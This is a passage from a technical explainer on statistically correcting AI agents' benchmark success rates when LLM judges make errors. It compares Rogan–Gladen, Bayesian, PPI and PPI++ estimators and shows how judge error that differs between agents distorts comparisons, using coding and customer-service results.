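A Bayesian analysis avoids impossible estimates by treating the true success rate, the TPR and the FPR as three unknown numbers between 0 and 1. Before seeing the data, the evaluator sets a prior, which is how plausible each value is. The prior can treat all values as equally likely. The analysis then gives more weight to combinations that fit both the judge's verdicts on the scored runs and its record on the validation runs. This produces a range of plausible success rates that accounts for uncertainty about the judge and stays between 0 and 1.

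In simulations by Flor and colleagues, the Bayesian estimates were slightly more accurate overall than those from the standard Rogan–Gladen formula, most clearly when the formula gave an impossible value. The Bayesian intervals were also slightly narrower than the Lang–Reiczigel intervals and similarly reliable.

A disputed survey from the COVID-19 pandemic shows why uncertainty about a small FPR matters. In early April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for COVID-19 antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the volunteers and the county's population, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. That was 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases, and it implied a much lower death rate among infected people than other studies had found.

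The main weakness was uncertainty about the test's FPR. In earlier trials, 2 of 401 people known to have no antibodies had tested positive, an FPR of about 0.5%. At that rate, about 17 of the survey's 50 positives would be false. But the trials were too small to rule out a higher rate. If the FPR were 1.5%, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing two or fewer false positives among 401 people, and all 50 of the survey's positives could be false.

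*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) compares treating the error rates as known with allowing for uncertainty in them, for a survey in which 1.5% of people tested positive. With an FPR of exactly 0.5% and a sensitivity of exactly 80%, the standard correction gives an infection rate of 1.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 1.9%. The Bayesian analysis, which used the trial results to account for uncertainty in both error rates, gives an interval from 0 to 1.8%. The survey was therefore compatible with almost no infections, as well as with a rate slightly above 1.5%.

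The Bayesian method also depends on assumptions about how much the test's error rates vary between trials. Bendavid and colleagues later added data from more trials, for a total of 13 on specificity and 3 on sensitivity, and combined them as if the error rates were the same everywhere. Gelman and Carpenter let the error rates differ between trials because the results varied too much for that assumption. With a weak prior on how much they could differ, the interval for the infection rate ran from 0 to 16%. It was this wide because three trials could not rule out that the test had very low sensitivity in the survey and missed most infections. With a stronger prior that sensitivity varies only moderately, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%.

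An evaluator who has measured a judge on only a few benchmarks faces the same choice. Pooling the results can make the error rates look too certain, while letting them vary freely between benchmarks can make the corrected score useless. When Gelman and Carpenter repeated their analysis with a range of priors, the middle estimate stayed about the same, but the ends of the interval moved. The code for the survey analysis is public, and *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) provides a version that other researchers can adapt.

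### Benchmarks that agents rarely pass

The same problem arises when a benchmark is very hard. Suppose a judge accepts 15 of an agent's 500 runs, or 3%. To check the judge, the evaluator gives it 100 runs that are known to have failed, and it rejects all of them. The estimated FPR is zero, so the standard correction counts all 15 acceptances as real successes. But a judge with an FPR of 3% would also reject all 100 runs about 5% of the time, and it would accept an average of 15 out of 500 failed runs, so the agent may not have solved any of the tasks.

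The judge would have to reject 1,000 failed runs without a mistake to lower that upper limit from 3% to 0.3%. But the lowest FPR for a language-model judge in the studies above was 7%, which would produce about 35 false acceptances in 500 failed runs. Having a person check the 15 accepted runs is much easier than measuring the judge's FPR precisely. This check would show how many of the accepted runs succeeded, but it wouldn't find any successes that the judge rejected.

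On benchmarks that agents almost always pass, the problem is instead false rejections. If an agent succeeds on 98% of tasks, even a small FNR can account for most of the rejected runs. The evaluator then needs many successful validation runs to tell real failures from false rejections.

### Testing whether an agent meets a required limit

Sometimes an evaluator doesn't need a precise success rate, only enough evidence that an agent fails less often than some limit, for example before releasing it. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for this that allows for the judge's errors. It has three steps:

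1. Work out how many runs the judge would reject if the agent's failure rate were exactly at the limit. This is FNR + J × limit. With the judge from the running example and a limit of 10%, it is 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 16%.
2. Subtract a safety margin for uncertainty in the scored runs and in both error rates. With 500 scored runs and 100 validation runs of each kind, the margin is 5.3 points for a test with a 5% risk of passing an agent at the limit.
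3. Pass the agent only if the judge rejects fewer runs than the resulting threshold, here about 10.7%.

The margin grows when there are fewer labels, so the test is stricter when the judge's error rates are poorly measured. This protects against passing a bad agent, but it can make the test nearly impossible for a good one to pass. The example's judge wrongly rejects 10% of successful runs, so even an agent that never failed would have an expected rejection rate of 10%, just below the threshold. Under the paper's formula, that agent would pass only about 60% of the time. If people instead labeled 200 randomly chosen runs, they would find no failures and could pass the agent with confidence.

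Feng and colleagues show that the judge-based test is more likely to pass a good agent than a test that uses the human labels alone only when there are many judged runs and the judge is accurate enough. For an agent with a 20% failure rate and a limit of 25%, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures would need to be right about 89% of the time on each, and the judge in the running example is well below that.

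Their experiments support this, though they tested only language models that classify toxic comments and one that answers potentially harmful questions, not agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The test kept the risk of wrongly passing a model at about 5%, and it beat using human labels alone when the judge was good. It would have done better still if it had used the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap, and it shrinks as people label more validation runs.

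The 5% guarantee is also approximate, because it relies on the estimated rates following a bell-shaped distribution. This approximation is poor when the validation sample is tiny or failures are very rare, which is a serious limitation for safety tests, where the required failure rate may be well below 1%. Feng and colleagues suggest more exact methods for such cases. They also warn against choosing a judge using the same labels that measure its error rates. The judge that looks best on a small sample is often partly lucky, so the test would pass too many bad agents.

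## Correcting with a random sample of human-checked runs

An evaluator who checks some of the agent's own runs doesn't need to borrow the judge's error rates from elsewhere. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the judge scores every run, people label a random few, and the labels show how far off the judge's average is. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for scientists who use machine-learning predictions in place of measurements. For averages, it is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey sampling.

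In the running example, it works like this:

1. The judge reads all 500 runs and accepts 270, a judged rate of 0.54.
2. The evaluator draws 100 of the runs at random, and experts label them.
3. For each labeled run, the evaluator subtracts the verdict from the label. This gives −1 for an accepted failure, +1 for a rejected success and 0 when the judge was right. A typical audit contains 18 accepted failures and 4 rejected successes, so the average difference is (4 − 18) / 100 = −0.14.
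4. The evaluator adds this average to the judged rate: 0.54 − 0.14 = 0.40.

Another random draw might contain 15 accepted failures and 5 rejected successes, which would give 44%. The size of this random error depends on how much the differences vary from run to run. Their variance is 0.22 − 0.14² = 0.20, where 0.22 is the share of runs the judge gets wrong. The labels have a variance of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. With 100 labels and a very large number of judged runs, the 95% interval is ±8.8 points, compared with ±9.6 points for the labels alone.

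### Why the estimate stays valid with a bad judge

The PPI estimate has three parts:

estimate = success rate in the audit + judged rate on all runs − judged rate in the audit

Because the audit is random, the last two parts have the same expected value however bad the judge is, so they cancel on average and leave the true success rate. A judge that gave random verdicts would make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

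The evaluator also doesn't need to know what misleads the judge. In a hypothetical example from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a student tests a prompt that asks for plainer writing, but the judge rewards length and so penalizes the shorter answers. A random set of human ratings corrects for this even if the student never notices the cause. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) separately checked the theory and found that PPI's intervals were valid, while an earlier method for correcting predictions needed very strong assumptions.

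PPI requires a randomly drawn audit sample and accurate human labels. As with Feng and colleagues' test, the evaluator must not use the audit labels to choose the judge or its prompt. The usual confidence intervals can fail when the audit contains very few judge errors.

Those intervals also assume that the evaluator fixed the number of labels in advance. If the evaluator instead keeps labeling until the result looks clear, the intervals lose their 95% guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives intervals that remain valid in this case and uses the judge's verdicts to choose which items people check.

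### How much weight to give the judge

A valid estimate can still be imprecise. If the judge is poor, PPI can do worse than ignoring it, because the verdicts add more noise than information. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = success rate in the audit + λ × (judged rate on all runs − judged rate in the audit)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. PPI++ instead picks the weight from the data to make the variance as small as possible. With a large enough audit, the result is never less precise than the labels alone. (The original formula takes the first judged rate from the unlabeled runs only, which rescales λ but leads to the same best estimate.)

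When labels and verdicts are both yes or no, the best weight is the success rate among accepted runs minus the success rate among rejected runs, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. In the example, that is 0.67 − 0.09 = 0.58.

Suppose the judge accepted 54% of all 500 runs, but an audit of 100 runs happens to include 60 that it accepted. Of these 60 runs, 40 succeeded, and so did 4 of the 40 rejected runs. The audit's success rate is 44%, which is probably too high because the audit contains too many accepted runs. PPI subtracts the full six-point excess and gives 38%. PPI++ estimates the weight as 40/60 − 4/40 = 0.57, so it subtracts 3.4 points and gives 40.6%. Weighting the audit's success rates for accepted and rejected runs by the proportion of each among all 500 runs gives the same answer: 0.54 × 0.67 + 0.46 × 0.10 = 0.406.

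### Audits with unequal probabilities

An evaluator may want to check some kinds of run more often than others. For example, a third of the runs accepted in the running example are failures, but only 9% of the rejected runs are successes, so labels on accepted runs reveal more. Augmented inverse-probability weighting allows for this by dividing each difference by the probability that the evaluator would audit that run:

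estimate = judged rate + (sum of (label − verdict) / audit probability) / number of runs

Suppose the evaluator audits each accepted run with probability 0.3 and each rejected run with probability 0.1. On average, this produces 81 labels on accepted runs and 23 on rejected ones.

| Audited runs | Judge errors found | Weight of each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 accepted | 27 failures | −1 / 0.3 | −90 |
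| 23 rejected | 2 successes | +1 / 0.1 | +20 |

The weighted contributions add up to −70, or −0.14 per run over 500 runs, so the estimate is again 40%. Without the weights, the correction would be (2 − 27) / 104 = −0.24, and the estimate would be 30%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the formula reduces to PPI when every run has the same probability of being checked. Like PPI, the formula doesn't require an accurate judge, but the evaluator must know each run's probability of being checked, and none can be zero. If nobody checked rejected runs, the audit would miss all the false rejections, and the estimate would converge to 36%.

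Sampling runs with unequal probabilities helps only slightly here. The best split puts about two-thirds of the labels on accepted runs and reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision by about 6%.

### How many labels each method needs

Suppose an evaluator wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus five percentage points, and can apply the automated judge to as many runs as necessary at almost no cost. The number of human labels needed is then the variance that each label contributes multiplied by about 1,537, which is (1.96 / 0.05)².

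| Method | Variance per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no judge | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.240 | 369 |
| PPI | 0.22 − 0.14² = 0.200 | 308 |
| PPI++ | 0.240 × (1 − 0.348) = 0.157 | 241 |
| Rogan–Gladen, equal numbers of successes and failures | 2 × (0.60² × 0.21 + 0.40² × 0.09) / 0.60² = 0.500 | 768 |

The 0.348 in the third row is the squared correlation between verdicts and labels. For yes-or-no data, this equals J² × true rate × (1 − true rate) / (judged rate × (1 − judged rate)), which here is 0.36 × 0.24 / (0.54 × 0.46). The last row uses the Rogan–Gladen variance from the previous section, with half of the labels in each group. The best split would lower its total only to about 666.

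*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a more general method for calculating how many human ratings a target precision requires. The same arithmetic also applies to the real judges discussed earlier, again for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time. Using human labels alone would require 369 of them in every case.

| Judge | J | PPI | PPI++ | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
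| GPT-4o, web browsing | 0.70 | 224 | 190 | 397 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer service | 0.47 | 406 | 291 | 1,446 |
| GPT-5 mini, customer service | 0.24 | 534 | 346 | about 6,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol, customer service | 0.14 | 435 | 353 | about 7,800 |

For three of the four judges, ordinary PPI would need more labels than using no judge. PPI++ always saves some labels in theory, but with the two weakest judges it saves less than 7%, hardly enough to justify the extra work. Rogan–Gladen is worse than using labels alone, even with the best judge.

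Rogan–Gladen can save labels only if the judge has the same error rates on several agents. In the running example, its 768 validation labels are fewer than separate PPI++ audits would need once there are four agents to score (about 964). The margin of error then ranges from about 7 points either side for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time to about 4 points for one that succeeds 70% of the time. The scores also share their errors, so if the validation sample happens to understate the FPR, every agent's corrected score will be too high.

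Sharing also requires the judge to err equally often on every agent. An evaluator can check this only by labeling some runs from each agent, so sharing saves less labeling, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out.

#### When PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen

Chen and colleagues proved that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. The proof assumes that the labeled runs are a random sample of the runs being scored and that J is positive. PPI++ has even lower variance, and no other standard estimator has lower variance than PPI++ in large samples when labels and verdicts are both yes or no.

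Rogan–Gladen does worse because it uses the human labels only to estimate how often the judge errs. In a random audit, the share of successes is also an estimate of the true success rate, and Rogan–Gladen ignores it. Chen and colleagues also studied a method that estimates the success rate and both error rates together from all the data. This method is as precise as PPI++, so modeling the judge's errors does not in itself reduce precision.

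They tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with three pairs of models and two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. They treated a random 10% of the votes as labeled, which is only 41 to 49 votes per pair. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these total widths:

| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 points |
| PPI | 35–44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |

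PPI++ clearly did better than Rogan–Gladen here, but not better than using no judge. By the standard formula, 41 to 49 votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and using them seems not to have reduced the number of labels needed.

### When the success rate changes

The proof does not cover labels that come from somewhere other than the scored data, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* leaves differences between the two to future work. A summary accompanying the paper's conference version describes the PPI approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels.

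Lee and colleagues' main argument for Rogan–Gladen is that it remains unbiased when the success rate changes but the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same, while PPI becomes biased. The success rate can change because evaluators often label a validation set once and keep it for months, while the agents they score get better or worse.

Suppose the validation runs come from an older agent that succeeded 20% of the time. The example's judge would have accepted 42% of its runs, an average error of 22 points. The new agent succeeds 40% of the time and has a judged rate of 54%, so the three methods give, on average:

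| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.60 | 40% |
| PPI | 0.54 − 0.22 | 32% |
| PPI++ | 0.20 + 0.39 × (0.54 − 0.42) | 25% |

When the human labels come from an older, weaker agent, PPI subtracts too much from the new agent's score, because a lenient judge overstates a weak agent's score by more than a strong agent's. PPI++ does even worse, because it gives more weight to the old agent's labels and less to the new agent's verdicts. Its confidence interval would not show the error, and more labels from the old agent would only narrow the interval around the wrong score.

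In a simulation of this kind, Lee and colleagues kept the scored runs' success rate at 50% and varied the validation runs' rate from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased across that range. With the judge in the example, PPI would be off by 10 points at either end.

Each method therefore needs something different to stay the same between the validation runs and the scored runs:

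- **Rogan–Gladen** needs the same TPR and FPR.
- **PPI** needs the same average difference between label and verdict.
- **PPI++**, with its best weight, needs the same success rate among accepted runs and the same success rate among rejected runs.

A random audit of the scored runs meets all three conditions if the evaluator draws it properly. Lee and colleagues' objection then doesn't apply, and PPI++ is the better choice. With old labels, PPI and PPI++ are unsafe whenever the success rate might have changed, and the evaluator is usually trying to find out whether it has.

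Rogan–Gladen is safer with old labels only if the judge has the same error rates on both sets of runs. This is most plausible when both sets come from the same agent and differ only because someone picked extra failures for the validation set. It is less plausible for a new agent, which may fail in other ways or describe its work differently. In the web-browsing results discussed earlier, applying the judge's overall error rates to Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved its score further from the experts' figure. Lee and colleagues accept that features such as response length can affect the judge, and suggest measuring the error rates separately for short and long responses.

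### Why a judge often can't save more than half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many runs the judge scores.

The first of the proof's two steps shows that the squared correlation between verdicts and labels, ρ², limits how many labels the judge can save. Labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many labels used alone. PPI++ reaches this limit when there are unlimited judged runs. In the running example, ρ² is 0.348 and the factor is 1.53, which is the ratio of 369 to 241.

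The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time but no more often than the agent succeeds. The paper uses this condition to define a judge that is no more accurate than the model.

For example, suppose an agent fails on 100 of 1,000 runs and the judge makes 100 errors. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 failures and also wrongly rejects 100 successes. Every accepted run is then a success, so nobody needs to check those. But the 200 rejected runs are half successes and half failures, and the verdict can't be used to tell them apart.

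All the remaining variance comes from this group, which contributes 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05. Without the judge, the variance would be 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The judge removes 44% of the variance, so one label with the judge gives as much precision as 1.8 labels without it. As the agent's success rate approaches 100%, this factor rises toward 2 but never reaches it. Any other arrangement of the judge's errors gives a smaller factor.

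For instance, if the running example's judge evaluated an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, it would agree with the human labels on 88% of runs. Estimating the success rate to within five points would take about 138 labels without the judge and 105 with it, so the judge would reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of only 1.3.

A judge that often agrees with human labels doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. When 90% of an agent's runs succeed, a judge that accepts a random 90% of them without reading any will, on average, agree with the labels 82% of the time and report the correct success rate. But its verdicts contain no information about which runs succeeded, so they can't save any labels.

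#### Does the limit apply to agents?

The limit matters most when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Dorner and colleagues set up one experiment this way, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The judge answered each question itself and accepted the other model's answer if it matched. The factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It also stayed below 2 when GPT-4 judged in place of experts on MT-Bench, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers.

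Checking an agent's work can be much easier than doing it, especially if the judge can inspect files or a database. Many agents also fail so often that the judge is right more often than they succeed. In Im's customer-service runs, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the annotators on 74% of runs, and the agents had succeeded on about 57%, so the limit doesn't apply. That makes larger savings possible but not necessarily likely, and the judge's error rates here imply a savings factor of only about 1.3.

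A more accurate judge allows larger savings. The maximum is a factor of 4 if the judge makes half as many errors as the agent has failures, and a factor of 20 if it makes a tenth as many. Savings above a factor of 2 occur in other fields. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labeled images with PPI and 449 without it.

The proof also assumes that the evaluator draws the labels uniformly at random and uses an unbiased estimator. Dividing runs into groups and auditing each group separately can help if the judge is better than the agent in some groups. Dorner and colleagues tried this with the 57 subjects in MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject.

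Another way around the limit is to accept a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the labels make plausible. This stops a small, unlucky audit from producing extreme values, but adds some bias if the range is wrong. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. A 30% reduction is about what 43% more labels would achieve.

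## Comparing agents when the judge errs differently on each

To check whether an updated agent is better than the old version, a team can run both on the same benchmark, score them with the same judge and compare their success rates. If the judge has the same error rates on both versions, the gap between the judged rates is J times the true gap, as shown earlier, so dividing it by J recovers the true gap.

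A judge's error rate can depend on which agent it is judging, because agents fail in different ways. One agent may fail obviously while another leaves work that looks finished. This is called differential error, and it can make two equally good agents look different or make the worse one look better. Medical tests have a similar problem, which epidemiologists call spectrum bias. A test may detect advanced disease much more reliably than early disease, so its sensitivity may differ between clinics with different mixes of patients.

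### How unequal error rates distort a gap

Suppose an old agent and a new agent both succeed 40% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of the successful runs from each, but it accepts 30% of the old agent's failed runs and 40% of the new agent's.

| | Old agent | New agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Judged success rate | 54% | 60% | 6 points |
| Corrected with the old agent's error rates | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

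The last row shows a transported correction, which applies error rates measured on one agent to another. For the new agent, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50. The correction widens the false lead from 6 points to 10.

The general result follows in a few steps. Let δ be the part of the new agent's judged success rate that comes from the change in error rates:

δ = (new TPR − old TPR) × new true rate + (new FPR − old FPR) × (1 − new true rate)

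In the example, δ is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. The new agent's judged rate is what the old error rates would have produced, plus δ:

new judged rate = old FPR + old J × new true rate + δ

The transported correction subtracts the old FPR and divides by the old J, which leaves:

corrected new rate = new true rate + δ / old J

The error is therefore δ divided by J, or 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10 in the example. With a J of 0.25, the same δ would produce an error of 0.24.

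The raw judged gap is J × true gap + δ, so it differs from the true gap by δ − (1 − J) × true gap. The correction removes the shrinkage caused by J but enlarges the differential error δ, so it helps only when the true gap is large. With the error rates in the example, the corrected gap is closer to the truth than the raw gap only if the new agent is more than 24 points better than the old one or more than 12 points worse.

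Differential error can also reverse a comparison. If the new agent succeeded only 35% of the time, the judge would accept 57.5% of its runs and put it 3.5 points ahead, when it would really be 5 points behind. The transported correction would increase the false lead to 5.8 points. It cannot fix a wrong ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every agent's judged rate and divides by the same J, which leaves the order unchanged.

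Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) prove the same result in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* for error rates measured on any collection of runs, such as a validation sample pooled from several agents. Each agent's score then has its own bias, and the ranking of two agents reverses when the worse one's bias exceeds the better one's by more than the gap between their true scores.

They also tested the correction on a semi-synthetic benchmark with four agents. They gave it the exact average error rates of the validation runs, so bias could come only from applying those rates to each agent. The corrected scores were biased by up to 24.5 points, and their 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time. The correction never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 trials. Random audits of each agent's own runs kept the bias below 0.3 points. The simulation shows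 how badly a shared correction can fail, but not how often it does so with real agents.

### Judges accept more failures from stronger coding agents

The coding experiment in Li's study provides the most detailed evidence from real agents, covering 35 public submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. All used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model work through a command line, but with different models and settings. Their success rates ranged from 20% to 78%.

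Three judges assessed each agent's patches for the same 250 issues. They saw the issue and the patch, but not the agent's name or the test results, which served as reference labels. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through because of a service outage, so Li analyzed its results separately.

The median false-positive rates given earlier conceal large differences between agents:

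| Judge | Median FPR | Lowest FPR | Highest FPR | Correlation with agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 8% | 95% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 10% | 90% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 2% | 69% | 0.87 |

Agents fail on different issues, and some issues may be harder to judge than others. The correlations in the last column account for this by comparing each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same issue. On this measure, the judges' FPR was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful patches, but this difference was smaller, so J was lower for stronger agents.

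To check that the pattern wasn't an artifact of the method, Li shuffled the verdicts 200 times among agents that had the same outcome on the same issue. None of the shuffles produced a correlation as strong as the real one.

One plausible explanation is that a strong agent's failed patch looks more like a correct solution. The study can't confirm this because it only observed existing agents, which differ in style, model and settings as well as capability.

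Fine-tuned judges also do worse on stronger models' work. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a math problem, using answers from older and weaker models. They used three judge models with three training methods each, and all nine judges were less accurate on answers from newer and stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer models' answers instead improved accuracy in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 points. These judges compared pairs of answers, so the results don't show how their false-positive rates would change.

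#### Comparing successive versions

Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. With three judges, this gave 60 comparisons. On average, the judges overstated the change from the old version to the new one by 2.8 points. Differential error added about 6.8 points in the new version's favor, and shrinkage subtracted about 4. The average absolute error in the raw gap was 3.8 points.

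Correcting each new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. This happened because the correction removed the shrinkage that had been offsetting the differential error, then divided the remaining error by a small J. The median J for these pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38, depending on the judge. Dividing 6.8 points by a J of one third gives about 20 points.

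Sampling noise caused some of the increase in error. In simulations of a judge without differential error, the correction still made the average error about 1.7 times as large, compared with 5.2 times in the real comparisons. The increase also depends on the judge. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, partial results show the average error rising from 3.5 points before the correction to 5.2 after it.

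Uncorrected judge scores sometimes showed an improvement that the tests did not establish. One pair compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a later configuration that used more reasoning effort and a newer version of mini-SWE-agent. On the tests, the success rate changed by −0.4 points (95% interval −5.2 to +4.4). The uncorrected scores showed an improvement of 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 9.6 points with GPT-6 Sol, and both intervals excluded zero.

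Eight of the 60 comparisons were such cases, and in three others a judge missed an improvement that the tests detected. The simulated judge without differential error would produce roughly 20 cases rather than 11, because it would miss more improvements with nothing to offset the shrinkage. The differential error therefore did less harm to raw comparisons than to corrected ones, though it made some upgrades look more certain than they were.

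#### Test errors and a second group of agents

If the tests wrongly failed more of the stronger agents' patches, some of the apparent judge errors would be correct verdicts. Li had GPT-5.5 review 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted, with the maintainers' fix for comparison. It rated 23% of them correct, but this share did not rise with the agent's success rate. GPT-5.5 could make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human has reviewed these patches yet.

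Li later repeated the capability analysis with eight agents built on OpenHands, a different program for running coding agents. The average correlation was 0.94, and the judges' FPR was 18 to 28 points higher for the four stronger agents than for the four weaker ones. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to mini-SWE-agent. But Li used the same judges and the same 250 issues, and the agents differed in model, budget and release date. The eight agents also included no pairs of successive versions, so Li could not use them to retest the transported correction.

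### When the judge prefers the worse agent

On τ-bench's retail tasks, a strong judge ranked the wrong agent first. The database check put Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 points ahead of GPT-4o, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 11.8 to 24.1. As described earlier, this judge often rejected Claude's successful conversations for breaking a rule that the database check doesn't cover. A team that wanted only the right database changes would have released the worse agent if it had relied on this judge.

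Across Li's four judges, correcting one agent's score with the judge's error rates on the other agent gave an average error of 46 points on the retail tasks, about four times the error of the uncorrected scores. Three-quarters of the corrected scores fell below 0% or above 100%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a similar reversal on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points. The transported correction used error rates measured on Qwen, and PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models.

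| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma | J on Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Transported correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

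Gemma was better at biology, but both judges put Qwen ahead, and the correction roughly doubled or tripled the false lead. The main cause was a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the confident reversal but left intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by 9 or 10 points. Both PPI++ estimates used the same random split of the questions, so one unlucky split could explain both errors.

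#### Can J warn of a bad comparison?

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends measuring J separately on each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In biology, this would have given a clear warning that J differed between the models, because the intervals excluded zero for both judges.

In math, the transported correction put Qwen significantly ahead when the models were almost equal. The same checks had not revealed the problem, since J was moderate for both models and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The paper therefore treats a large difference in J as a warning, but does not treat a small one as proof that a shared correction is safe.

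The bias can also be large when the difference in J is zero. Suppose the judge in the running example accepted 10 percentage points more of both the new agent's successful runs and its failed runs. Its TPR would rise from 0.90 to 1.00 and its FPR from 0.30 to 0.40, so J would be 0.60 for both agents. But δ would be 0.10, and the transported correction would be wrong by about 17 points. Comparing TPR and FPR separately between the agents would reveal this problem.

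Small samples are another reason for caution. An evaluator would need about 350 labeled failures from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between FPRs of 0.30 and 0.40. If the agents fail 60% of the time, that means labeling nearly 600 randomly chosen runs from each, which would be enough to compare the agents directly.

### Correcting by run length or task type

If judges make more errors on long runs, and the new agent produces more long runs than the old one, the evaluator can measure the error rates separately for short and long runs. Suppose the example's judge accepts 20% of short failed runs, 50% of long failed runs, and 90% of all successful runs, whichever agent produced them. Two-thirds of the old agent's failures are short, so the judge's FPR on that agent is 0.30, while two-thirds of the new agent's failures are long, so its FPR there is 0.40.

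The evaluator corrects the new agent's short and long runs separately:

| New agent's runs | Number | Accepted | FPR | J | Corrected success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200 | 110 (55%) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 50% | 100 |
| Long | 300 | 190 (63%) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 33% | 100 |

The total is 200 successes in 500 runs, which matches the true rate of 40%. The method works here because the judge has the same error rates for both agents on runs of similar length. It also requires each group to have labeled successes and failures and a J well above zero.

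Judges seem to be less sensitive on longer web-agent runs. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench that divided the runs into three groups by length. The sensitivity of three judges ranged from 84% to 88% on the shortest group and from 18% to 48% on the longest. This doesn't prove that length causes the errors, since long runs may differ in other ways.

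J can't be higher than sensitivity, so the weakest of these judges has a J of at most 0.18 on long runs. The correction would therefore be least precise on long runs, where it is most needed.

#### When the groups miss the cause

Grouping runs by the wrong feature leaves the bias in place. Li tested a very fine-grained version of this correction on the coding agents. For each patch, Li predicted the judge's verdict from how often the judge had accepted other agents' patches for the same issue with the same test result. This accounts for any effect of task type, because every issue is its own group.

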